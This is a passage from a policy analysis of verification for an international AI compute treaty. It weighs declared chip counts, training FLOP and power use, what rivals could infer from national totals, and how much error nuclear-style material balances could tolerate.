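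For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A site list is still a useful supplement, especially for large sites, because other governments have the means to check what a state reports about them.

### Electrical power

Electrical power measures a data centre's load on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, State A's chips would draw about 2,000 megawatts at full load, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

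Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could estimate a data centre's FLOP from its electricity use, although they warn that this might reveal only large violations. They note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to test whether the official figures are too high. Inspectors could use power in the same way to judge whether a declared chip count is plausible.

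Power would work badly as the limit itself. State A could double its computing under a 2,000-megawatt cap by switching to chips that do twice the work per watt. A large load also doesn't prove that a site runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and smelters and chip factories also draw power around the clock. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could hide a data centre inside a power station, where inspectors would have trouble separating its consumption from the plant's own.

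Reporting a large site's power use reveals relatively little, since electricity companies already record it and outsiders can estimate it. Hourly readings would reveal more, because they could show when a long computation started and stopped.

### Matching rules to quantities

| Treaty rule | Quantity that decides it | Evidence for checking it | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | Largest total FLOP for any one model, over all its training | Chip-hours and operators' records | Splitting a run between stages or sites |
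| Cap on national capacity | Installed H100-equivalents | Serial numbers, production and trade records, power | Unlisted chips and favourable conversions |
| Freeze on growth | H100-equivalents added, minus those exported or destroyed | Factory, customs and scrapping records | Smuggling and false scrapping |
| Ban on undeclared clusters | List of sites above the size limit | Satellite images, power, informants | Clusters just below the limit |
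| Notification of large runs | Expected FLOP and start date | Chip-hours used afterwards | Low estimates and training labelled as inference |

None of these five rules depends on total FLOP over a period or electrical power. Both are still useful to inspectors, so a treaty could leave them out of regular declarations and let inspectors request them when another figure looks wrong. Each extra quantity in a regular report lets rivals learn more, even in years when nobody suspects anything.

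No single declared quantity works for every rule. State A could be far below a cap on capacity while one of its laboratories trains a model a hundred times over the limit on training compute, because a run of that size needs only a small share of the country's chips. A treaty with both caps would need states to report both quantities, or a capacity cap low enough to make large runs impossible. A cap that low would also rule out most ordinary uses of AI.

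### What the proposals would have states declare

The declarations in MIRI's draft are among the most detailed. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with their location, the type, number and serial numbers of their chips, and details of how the chips connect. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country. Data centre operators would also declare the work their chips do, which inspectors could check by repeating some of it. State A could have to report up to two million serial numbers four times a year. A national cap would need only one figure from each state, but the draft does not cap the number of chips in monitored facilities. It limits training runs and undeclared clusters, so it needs the sites and much of the detail.

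States would send their registers to a new technical body, overseen by a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The body would share information about declared training runs with both of them. A smaller party would therefore report its projects to the two strongest AI powers, and those two would report to each other.

The draft treaty for a global compute cap is much vaguer. States would report the amount and locations of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to an international authority. The draft does not specify how many chips make a large concentration, and it defines advanced hardware as chips that can build AI systems above 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 at State A's assumed speed could perform that many operations in under 12 days, so the definition would cover a lot of ordinary equipment. Two governments could interpret this clause honestly and still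 submit lists of very different lengths.

Baker describes a system of chip accounting, modelled on nuclear inspections, in which states would report the existence, locations, specifications and serial numbers of their most advanced AI chips to an international organisation. They would also declare the machines that make the chips, so that inspectors could look for hidden production. He presents this to show that familiar methods could work, and says explicitly that it is not a policy recommendation. Wasil and colleagues start from the two violations that verifiers would have to detect, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They propose that inspectors compare the chips they find with states' declared inventories, but do not draft a declaration.

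Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's draft and the studies by Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five of those seven also include some form of reporting on compute use. The eighth has neither and relies on tracking chip production, which five of the others also do.

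Judging by these numbers, researchers seem to find it easier to agree on counting chips than on reporting what the chips do. The evidence is limited, because MIRI researchers wrote two of the eight proposals, and the survey selected proposals that describe enforcement in detail. It also records only whether a proposal includes each type of measure, so a national total and a list of every serial number might both count as a registry. Some of its classifications are debatable too. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten do not credit Wasil and colleagues with reports on use, although Wasil and colleagues propose activity logs on chips for inspectors to read.

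There is much less agreement on limits. Only four of the eight proposals set any, and their ceilings for a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In State A, 100,000 chips would reach the lower figure in under three hours and the higher one in about 116 days. Two of the four also cap computing speed, one at 10^19 FLOP/s and the other at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 and 100,000 of State A's chips.

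### Does counting suit a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, which is a general-purpose capability. They point out that the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that countries compete over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that neither inspections nor ceilings would work for any of these. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

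The versatility of AI models is a strong argument against rules on how people use AI, but a cap on chips does not require inspectors to tell military customers from civilian ones. A declaration of chip inventory stays correct when the chips are put to a different use, as long as the inventory itself stays the same.

Chip-hours are also easier to limit than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, since a ceiling on chips limits chip-hours too. Their point about model weights is harder to answer, because anyone with a copy can make another almost for free. Scher and colleagues largely accept this in MIRI's draft. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit of 10^24 FLOP, many of them public, and try to restrict further training of these models rather than possession of them.

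Arms control has also covered civilian industries. Baker points out that almost all states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, including fuel for power stations, and accept inspections of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers civilian plants that make certain toxic chemicals. These precedents are encouraging but only partly comparable, because far fewer businesses depend on nuclear material than on AI chips. Baker also thinks that governments are likely to accept only less costly verification for AI as long as they treat its security as a low priority.

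The number of sites might be manageable if the treaty covered only large ones. By Baker's count, the International Atomic Energy Agency made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these hold no AI chips, but inspectors might have to visit some of them to find out. Counting therefore looks much more practical for a treaty covering only large data centres than for one that starts at 16 chips.

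Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on hardware being visible. They want the United States and its allies to impose strict export controls on chips, on remote access to them, and on those already in circulation. Enforcing these controls requires knowing where chips are and who uses them, which is what a registry records. Their position is still coherent, because a country can refuse to sell chips without asking a rival for a truthful declaration. Their evidence of leaks shows a risk to both policies. They cite charges in Singapore against three men accused of misleading suppliers about where servers were going, and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services.

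Their most serious objection is that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's government would cheat. The choice of quantity can't change a government's intentions, but it can affect the chance of catching a violation. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon under it. A chip register with no search for undeclared sites would have the same weakness, however precise its entries.

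## What a rival can infer from a national compute total

A national total leaves out most of what the registers in the treaty proposals would contain. State A would report one figure, 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, without addresses, owners, customers or models. But a rival's analysts would combine that figure with satellite images, trade records and company accounts, and could then estimate how large and capable a model State A might train, where its chips came from, and whether its armed forces hold some of them. Each inference needs an assumption beyond the total, and some of those assumptions are very weak.

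### From the total to the largest training run

Suppose the analysts assume that State A could commit 30% of its chips, or 600,000, to one project for 90 days. At a combined speed of 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, those chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. The highest ceiling on a single run in the treaty proposals is 10^27 FLOP, so State A would have the hardware to exceed any of the proposed ceilings.

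The 30% is a guess. If only 5% of the chips were free for training, the largest run would be 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under that ceiling. At 60%, it would be 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The declared total is consistent with both because it does not show how a country divides its chips between training models and running them for customers.

Estimates for China show how little outsiders know about this split. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two independent estimates of the country's compute, one based on the number of chips and the other on the work they do. The demand-side half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. It assumes that the chips assigned to these services are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000, and adds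 128,000 for training. It then assumes that only 20% of all China's AI chips are working at any moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or between jobs. This gives a total of 2.8 million, of which the training cluster is less than 5%.

He describes the 20% as contested and uses a range of 10% to 30%, which puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. A truthful declaration would reveal the total, but analysts would still have to guess how many of the chips were free for a large training run.

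To work out the largest feasible run, a rival also needs to know something about individual sites. State A's 2,000,000 chips could be in ten data centres with 200,000 each, or in 2,000 with 1,000 each. One of the larger sites could complete 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and one of the smaller sites only 7.8 × 10^24. Developers can link sites, but slow connections between them reduce the speed of the run. The largest sites differ greatly between countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

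### From the run to the model's abilities

A given amount of compute produces a better model each year because developers improve their methods and data. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times, but the high end applies only to reproducing an ability that a leading model already has.

Over two years, these rates compound to a factor of between 9 and 3,600. If State A carried out its run of 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP two years from now, the result might equal that of a run of anywhere from 4.2 × 10^28 to 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP with today's methods. These estimates differ by a factor of 400. The same uncertainty about hardware would leave analysts unable to tell 5,000 chips from 2,000,000.

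The uncertainty is smaller if the analysts want to know whether State A could overtake every other country, because the catch-up rates do not apply and the amount of compute matters more. It is also smaller in a comparison between two countries, because improvements that spread to both cancel out. The uncertainty is greatest when State A is behind and the analysts want to know how soon it will match a model that exists elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, gives reasons why China's models may lag less than its hardware does. A follower can learn from the leader's choices, train on the leader's outputs (distillation), or steal the model's weights.

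In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that security risks grow in proportion to the compute behind a language model. They note that Chinese developers trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls. They also describe Ukraine's use of image and targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than one Nvidia H200. A rival could not detect such weapons from a national total. Gupta and Reddie would judge AI systems by testing what they can do across data, algorithms and compute.

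Gupta and Reddie's battlefield examples are narrow systems, so they do not show that compute is irrelevant to general-purpose models. Gupta and Reddie describe studies that found systematic gains from larger training runs, but they object to treating this relationship as a measure of the harm a model could do. If they are right, a national total reveals less about a state's military AI than its government might fear, but a treaty based on such totals also protects other states less.

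The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that this fixed threshold separates risky models from safer ones, or that it will stay useful, since the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. Analysts who estimate the abilities of a rival's models from its compute would have the same problem, because any conversion table would soon be out of date.

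### Hardware that the unit misjudges

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but memory often matters more when a model answers users. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, with low arithmetic speed to comply with export controls and unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the supply-side half of the April estimate, puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. It also rates the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. A rival that relied on a total declared in H100-equivalents would underestimate how many users these chips could serve.

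The world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, is growing faster than its capacity measured in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the first grew 4.6 times in a year while the second grew 2.6 times. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not reflect real performance. China's declared total could therefore overstate its training capacity and understate its capacity to run models.

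### From successive totals to factories and smuggling

A rival with two totals from a year apart can subtract the known changes in a state's chip stock and infer where the rest of the change came from. If State A's total rises from 2,000,000 to 2,300,000 H100-equivalents, and known trade and scrapping account for 200,000 of the rise, the other 100,000 must have come from its own factories or from smugglers.

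If the rival also knows how many silicon wafers those factories processed, it can estimate their yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose the wafers would have produced 200,000 H100-equivalents without any defects. The yield is then 50% if no chips were smuggled in, and 30% if 40,000 H100-equivalents were. The rival cannot tell from the totals which is true, but with an informant in either the factory or the smuggling network, it could work out both the yield and the number of smuggled chips. Chip makers guard their yields closely, and a government under export controls has an even stronger reason to hide its illicit purchases.

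For China, outsiders have already estimated most of these quantities, with wide margins of error. On its *Geopolitics of AI* page, Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The estimate covers chips and servers physically moved into the country and leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

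A truthful Chinese declaration would narrow this range sharply. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey uses Epoch's ownership data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's H100-equivalents to Chinese companies. The data include chips made in China but exclude smuggled ones. If China declared 1.8 million on its territory, American analysts could subtract 1.12 million and get 680,000, close to the median estimate for smuggling. The dates do not match exactly, and the figure for Chinese production is uncertain. Even so, Washington would learn whether its export controls had let through a few hundred thousand chips or more than a million. ChinaTalk wants a credible total for this purpose and argues that without one the United States is judging its controls by "hunches".

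A rival can compare a jump in a state's declared total with what the state could have produced domestically. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, and that Nvidia has 73 times as much of that memory in 2026. If China's declared total rose much faster than Huawei's supply allowed, a rival would suspect smuggled memory, smuggled chips, or a technical advance it had missed, and each would call for a different response.

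### Subtracting the known sites

A rival can also subtract the compute it has already found from the declared total. Suppose its analysts have identified 15 data centres in State A, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. They know that State A has at least about 1,500,000 H100-equivalents, but not how many more. If State A then declares about 2,000,000, they learn that about 500,000 are somewhere else, and some of those may be in secret or military facilities.

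The remainder is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres describes how outsiders estimate the size of a site. Researchers count the cooling units in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, convert this into electrical power, and then infer the number and type of chips. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with another good estimate, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. More generally, Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

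If the errors at State A's 15 sites were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the combined estimate would be within about 135,000 chips of the truth four times out of five. The remainder would then be between 365,000 and 635,000. Shared errors are more serious. If the analysts had misjudged a cooling design that all 15 sites use, the known sites might hold anything from 1,070,000 to 2,100,000 chips, and the remainder could be anything from zero to 930,000. Epoch once wrongly calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. The uncertainty in chip numbers is greater than these ranges show, because analysts often have to guess the chip type as well.

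Most of the remainder may also be ordinary. Satellites tend to miss smaller data centres, and some large ones have little visible cooling. Epoch notes that a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Other chips are in warehouses or on their way to customers. If State A acquires 400,000 chips a year and each waits two months to be installed, about 67,000 are uninstalled at any time. A rival that treats the whole remainder as military would badly overestimate State A's secret programme. State A might then have to reveal more about its civilian chips to correct the mistake.

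A treaty body could hardly avoid subtracting the compute at known sites from a state's declared total, because this is an obvious way to look for hidden sites. A small remainder reassures inspectors, but a large one exposes a secret facility, even if that facility complies with the treaty.

### How much outsiders already know

The public record is improving quickly. When Epoch AI launched its data centre database, it had located 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of the world's total (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026, when it was already out of date. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June analysis of Epoch's data, put the share at 26% on 31 March, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By 6 November, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 45%, with a 90% interval from 30%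 to 78%.

A declared total reveals more as a rival finds more of the state's chips. In this example, a rival that could find only 300,000 of State A's chips when it received the declaration would have learned little from the subtraction. If it later found sites with 1,500,000 chips, it could check old satellite images to see which sites existed on the reporting date, then subtract again. A government deciding whether to declare a total has to consider what other countries will be able to find later, as well as what they can find now.

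Ownership data cover more than three-quarters of the same stock. Koopmanschap and Barten count that stock in chips, while other accounts of Epoch's data use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database bases its estimates on chip makers' revenue, company statements and press reports. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and does not track where chips are or who uses them. It counts chips from delivery, which may be weeks or months before they start work in a data centre.

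Even without State A's cooperation, a rival could use ownership data to help estimate the total and site data to help work out what to subtract. It would learn most from a declaration when both kinds of data are poor.

### The United States and China

The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Applied to the world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, these shares would give the United States about 14.5 million and China about 2 million. Both figures are rough and will soon be out of date. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6 times a year, it passed 30 million around the end of August.

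For the United States, the main uncertainty is the size of publicly known sites. American local authorities publish building and air-quality permits, which often list a data centre's backup generators. Companies announce projects to investors, and grid operators report large new connections. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry shows how much anyone can learn about a single site. It estimates that the data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of computing power and a capital cost of $9 billion. It also lists four types of Google chip and projects growth to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Who uses the chips is less certain, and the entry describes Google DeepMind's role as speculative.

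Estimates for China vary much more, partly because analysts count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from Epoch's ownership data | Chips bought legally or made in China, without smuggled or rented ones | 1.12 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply side, April 2026 | Legal purchases, domestic and smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million (90% range 1.8–4.8 million) |
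| ChinaTalk, demand side, April 2026 | Chips needed for China's estimated workloads | 2.8 million (1.9–5.6 million if 10–30% of chips are working) |
| ChinaTalk, revised model, November 2026 | As in the April supply-side estimate | About 6 million, implied by its figures for rented chips |

The agreement between the two April estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand-side result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. ChinaTalk thinks the number is right within an order of magnitude but would be surprised if it were much more accurate. The November figure is inferred from ChinaTalk's statements that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply and amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The increase since April reflects both real growth and a new model. In April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third.

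Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated figures for China's known computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. A lower bound is a poor basis for planning because it sets no limit on how strong a rival might be. A verified national total would set that limit.

Rented chips are easier for a rival to observe. Most foreign data centres with probable Chinese tenants are in Malaysia, and three sites in the state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that will give it more information about such data centres. Suppliers will need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents, and data centres that do not answer questions about their customers will fall under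 suspicion. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule fully. If it does, American officials could subtract the rented chips from a Chinese declaration of compute use to better estimate what China has at home.

### Why the same declaration costs an opaque state more

Suppose State A reports its total to the nearest 100,000 chips. If its companies publish their plans and its local authorities publish permits, a rival might already place the total between 1.8 million and 2.2 million. The declaration would narrow that range by a factor of 4, or 2 bits. If State A is secretive, the rival's range might be 1 million to 3 million, and the same declaration would narrow it by a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits. Measured in bits, the declaration would reveal more than twice as much about the secretive state.

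A national compute total would probably reveal more about China than about the United States. China's total would help others estimate its chip smuggling and domestic output, while the American total would mostly confirm what investors already know. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to object to a rule that requires the same report from both countries. They could ask for something in return, such as looser export controls, or for less precise reports from both sides. American negotiators could reply that China would lose more because of its own secrecy and that the treaty needs the information.

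Openness has one disadvantage under this kind of declaration. If State A's companies publish exact chip counts for nearly all their sites, subtracting those counts from the national total will leave a small remainder, and a rival will have fewer innocent explanations for it. In a country with thorough commercial records, a rival could be quite confident that a remainder of 50,000 chips belonged to a government facility, whereas in a secretive country the same 50,000 could plausibly be at unlisted commercial sites. An open state might therefore be much more willing to declare its total civilian compute than a total that included military chips.

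### What a total reveals about posture

Even if a rival cannot judge how good State A's models are, it can estimate how much computing State A could quickly put into a sudden project. If State A declares 2,000,000 chips and the rival estimates that ordinary services keep 400,000 of them busy, 1,600,000 would be free. In 30 days, those chips could perform about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP if State A could use them together. If ordinary services needed 1,600,000 chips, the remaining 400,000 could perform only about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time. State A could still switch off those services in an emergency, so the declared total sets the upper limit on a sprint. The estimate of ordinary use shows how much of that total State A could use without disrupting services.

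Spare capacity is ambiguous, however. The 20% figure for China's working chips might reflect preparations for a large project, but it could equally reflect poor software, weak demand or a lack of buildings to house the chips. A rival that fears a sprint may assume the worst and build up its own reserve. State A could address that fear by reporting how heavily it uses its chips, but that would also disclose the split between training and ordinary use, which the total does not show.

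The growth rate is easier to interpret. If State A's total rose from 2,000,000 to 2,300,000 in a year while the world's stock grew 2.6 times, its share of the world's compute fell by more than half. At 15% a year, State A would need about five years to double its capacity, while a country growing at the world rate would need about nine months. The rival could conclude that State A is no longer a serious competitor, or that its government will soon become desperate enough to take risks. According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain's government feared revealing this kind of decline between the wars.

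Analysts already use such growth rates to estimate delays. ChinaTalk measures the effect of the new rental rule by how much later China's compute will reach a given level. In its model, for each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks, China's frontier compute is delayed by a little over a month more by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much the rule will block accounts for about half the spread in the results. A series of declared totals would let officials replace some of the model's assumptions with observations and tighten the rule where it had failed.

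Dependence on imports is the other weakness a rival could exploit. In the example year, State A acquired 400,000 chips, 300,000 of them from abroad. If foreign suppliers stopped selling and State A stopped exporting, its factories would add 100,000 chips a year and scrapping would remove 50,000, so its capacity would grow by 2.5% instead of 15%. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A rival that knew State A's total and its imports could estimate how long an embargo would take to have a significant effect. It could also tell when State A had stockpiled enough chips to withstand one.

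## How much error a treaty can tolerate

A rival can learn a lot from an accurate national total, so a state has reason to report the figure no more accurately than the treaty requires. The accuracy required depends on the treaty's rule. The tolerable error is the largest gap between the declared and true figures that could not hide a violation worth committing. A total that is wrong by 20,000 chips is accurate enough if a violation takes 100,000 chips, but useless if it takes 100.

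### Chips needed for a forbidden run

For a cap on single training runs, the tolerable error follows from the formula for a run's size:

**chips needed = FLOP in the run ÷ (speed per chip × time)**

One H100-equivalent running at State A's speed of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The treaty proposals would cap single runs at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, and the table also includes 10^26.

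| Ceiling on a single run | Chips needed over 90 days | Share of State A's total | Chips needed over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | 0.006% | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 0.06% | 317 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 0.6% | 3,170 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 6.4% | 31,700 |

State A's declared total would have to be accurate to within 0.006% to show that the state has not hidden enough chips for a 10^24 run. For comparison, ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's total in April 2026 was three million chips wide.

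The 90 days is an assumption, and a cheat who could go unnoticed for a year would need only a quarter as many chips. The tolerable error therefore shrinks as detection gets slower, and the speed of detection depends partly on how often states report. The chips' speed is also an assumption. An H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers is about twice State A's practical speed, so a very well-run hidden cluster might need little more than half the chips in the table.

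MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which thirteen chips could reach within 90 days. The draft doesn't require a cluster that small to be registered, so a state could break the limit without making a false entry in the register.

Even an exact total would not expose a forbidden run on 129 declared chips, which inspectors could catch only from records of use.

A cap on capacity tolerates more error. Suppose State A's cap is 2,500,000 H100-equivalents, and negotiators judge that an excess of less than 10% would not change the balance between the parties. The tolerable error is then 250,000 chips. The 10% is a political judgement, and a more nervous rival might insist on 2%, or 50,000 chips, which is still far more than the 10^24 ceiling allows. State A is also 500,000 chips below its cap, so it would have to hide that many just to reach the limit. A national total can therefore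 help to police a cap on capacity, but in a country of State A's size it cannot police a low cap on single runs.

### Significant quantities and missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, also works out its tolerance from the violation it wants to prevent. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The chip numbers in the table are the equivalent for a compute treaty.

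To find out whether a significant quantity has gone missing, inspectors draw up a balance for the period between two stocktakes:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and finds 545 kg at the end, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. If the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. If it is powder or liquid, inspectors expect a gap because every measurement has an error. The IAEA puts the normal error at 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for a separate waste store.

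An error of 1% is a larger weight of plutonium in a larger plant, but a bomb takes the same 8 kg everywhere. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, showed the effect at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant that was then in start-up testing. Lyman, a critic of safeguards at such plants, used a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990:

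**smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × amount handled**

The 3.29 is twice 1.645. If inspectors raise the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, measurement error alone will set it off 5% of the time. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold to have a 95% chance of setting it off. With an error of 1% and a yearly stocktake, the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. At the same error, inspectors could detect the loss of 8 kg only if the plant handled less than about 243 kg between stocktakes. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports that the IAEA's detection goals were also hard to meet at Barnwell, a plant the United States built in the 1970s, because of its size and measurement methods.

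The same thing happens with a national chip total. Suppose inspectors can check any country's total to within 5%. For a country with 50,000 chips, the error is 2,500, too small to hide the 12,900 chips needed for a 10^26 run. For State A, the error is 100,000, enough to hide seven clusters of that size. The error becomes large enough to hide one cluster when a country has about 257,000 chips. A treaty could therefore get useful assurance about hidden chips from the totals of its smaller parties, but much less from those of the countries that matter most.

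Gaps can also take years to explain. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed powder had stuck to the equipment, but its measurements of this residue had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years after the dispute became public to bring the gap below 10 kg.

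A compute treaty would have to choose its own rate of false alarms. At 5% per report, an honest state that reported four times a year would set off an alarm about once every five years. Lyman thinks nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more thefts, as the public accepts strict airport screening. False alarms are harder to accept between rivals, who may treat an alarm as grounds for leaving the treaty.

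### A balance for chips

Chips can be counted individually, so a chip balance could in principle close with no discrepancy. State A's production and trade figures for the example year imply a closing stock of 2,300,000 H100-equivalents, and any chips that inspectors can't find out of that total are unaccounted for. Inspectors have to count chips in warehouses and in transit as well as installed ones. Otherwise, the 67,000 chips that State A has waiting for installation would look like five hidden clusters, each able to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days.

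Counting errors are a small part of the problem, because inspectors can count chips exactly if they can find them. The larger errors come from chips that are missing from the records:

| Term | H100-equivalents | Assumed error | Chips that could be missing | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 5% | 100,000 | Old sales with no known owner |
| Imported | 300,000 | 3% | 9,000 | Smuggling |
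| Retired | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | False scrapping records |
| Made | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | Unreported output |
| Exported | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | Invented foreign buyers |
| Total | | | 116,000 | |

The 5% is roughly the share of the world's leading chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay untraced, and the other percentages are invented. The table adds the errors together because a cheat could exploit all of them at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that small violations can add up, for example when a state combines unexplained working time in declared data centres with chips at undeclared ones.

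With these figures, the balance could barely support a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which tolerates an error of 129,000 chips. State A would have almost no room to round its total or add noise to it. The balance could not support a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

The error in the opening stock is by far the largest, but it occurs only once. If the treaty tracks every new chip from the factory, the number of old chips in hiding cannot grow, and it will fall as they break down. The other four errors recur and total 16,000 chips a year in this example, so a patient cheat could collect enough chips for a 10^26 run within a year and 48,000 chips within three. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion", and its inspectors can look for it by adding up the gaps over several periods. Honest mistakes in both directions would partly cancel, while theft would keep pushing the total the same way.

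Converting chips into H100-equivalents adds an avoidable error. If the parties disagreed by 5% about the speed of State A's chips, State A's total would shift by 100,000 H100-equivalents even if no chips moved. Inspectors could prevent this by drawing up a separate balance for each chip model and converting only at the end. The IAEA similarly keeps separate accounts for different nuclear materials.

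The IAEA also lists ways a cheat might make a false balance of nuclear material look right, including overstating shipments, borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present, and leaving dummy items in place of the real ones. A data centre operator could similarly borrow servers or fill racks with dead chips. Inspectors could respond by making their random checks of serial numbers at several sites on the same day and testing whether the chips work.

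The less error a treaty can tolerate, the more chips inspectors must check. If State A had moved 129,000 of its 2,000,000 listed chips to a secret site, about 35 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. For the same chance, inspectors would need about 360 checks if State A had moved 12,900 chips, and about 35,000 if it had moved 129. Baker and colleagues limit their study to rules on thousands of chips running for months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

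### Limits of finding hidden chips from outside

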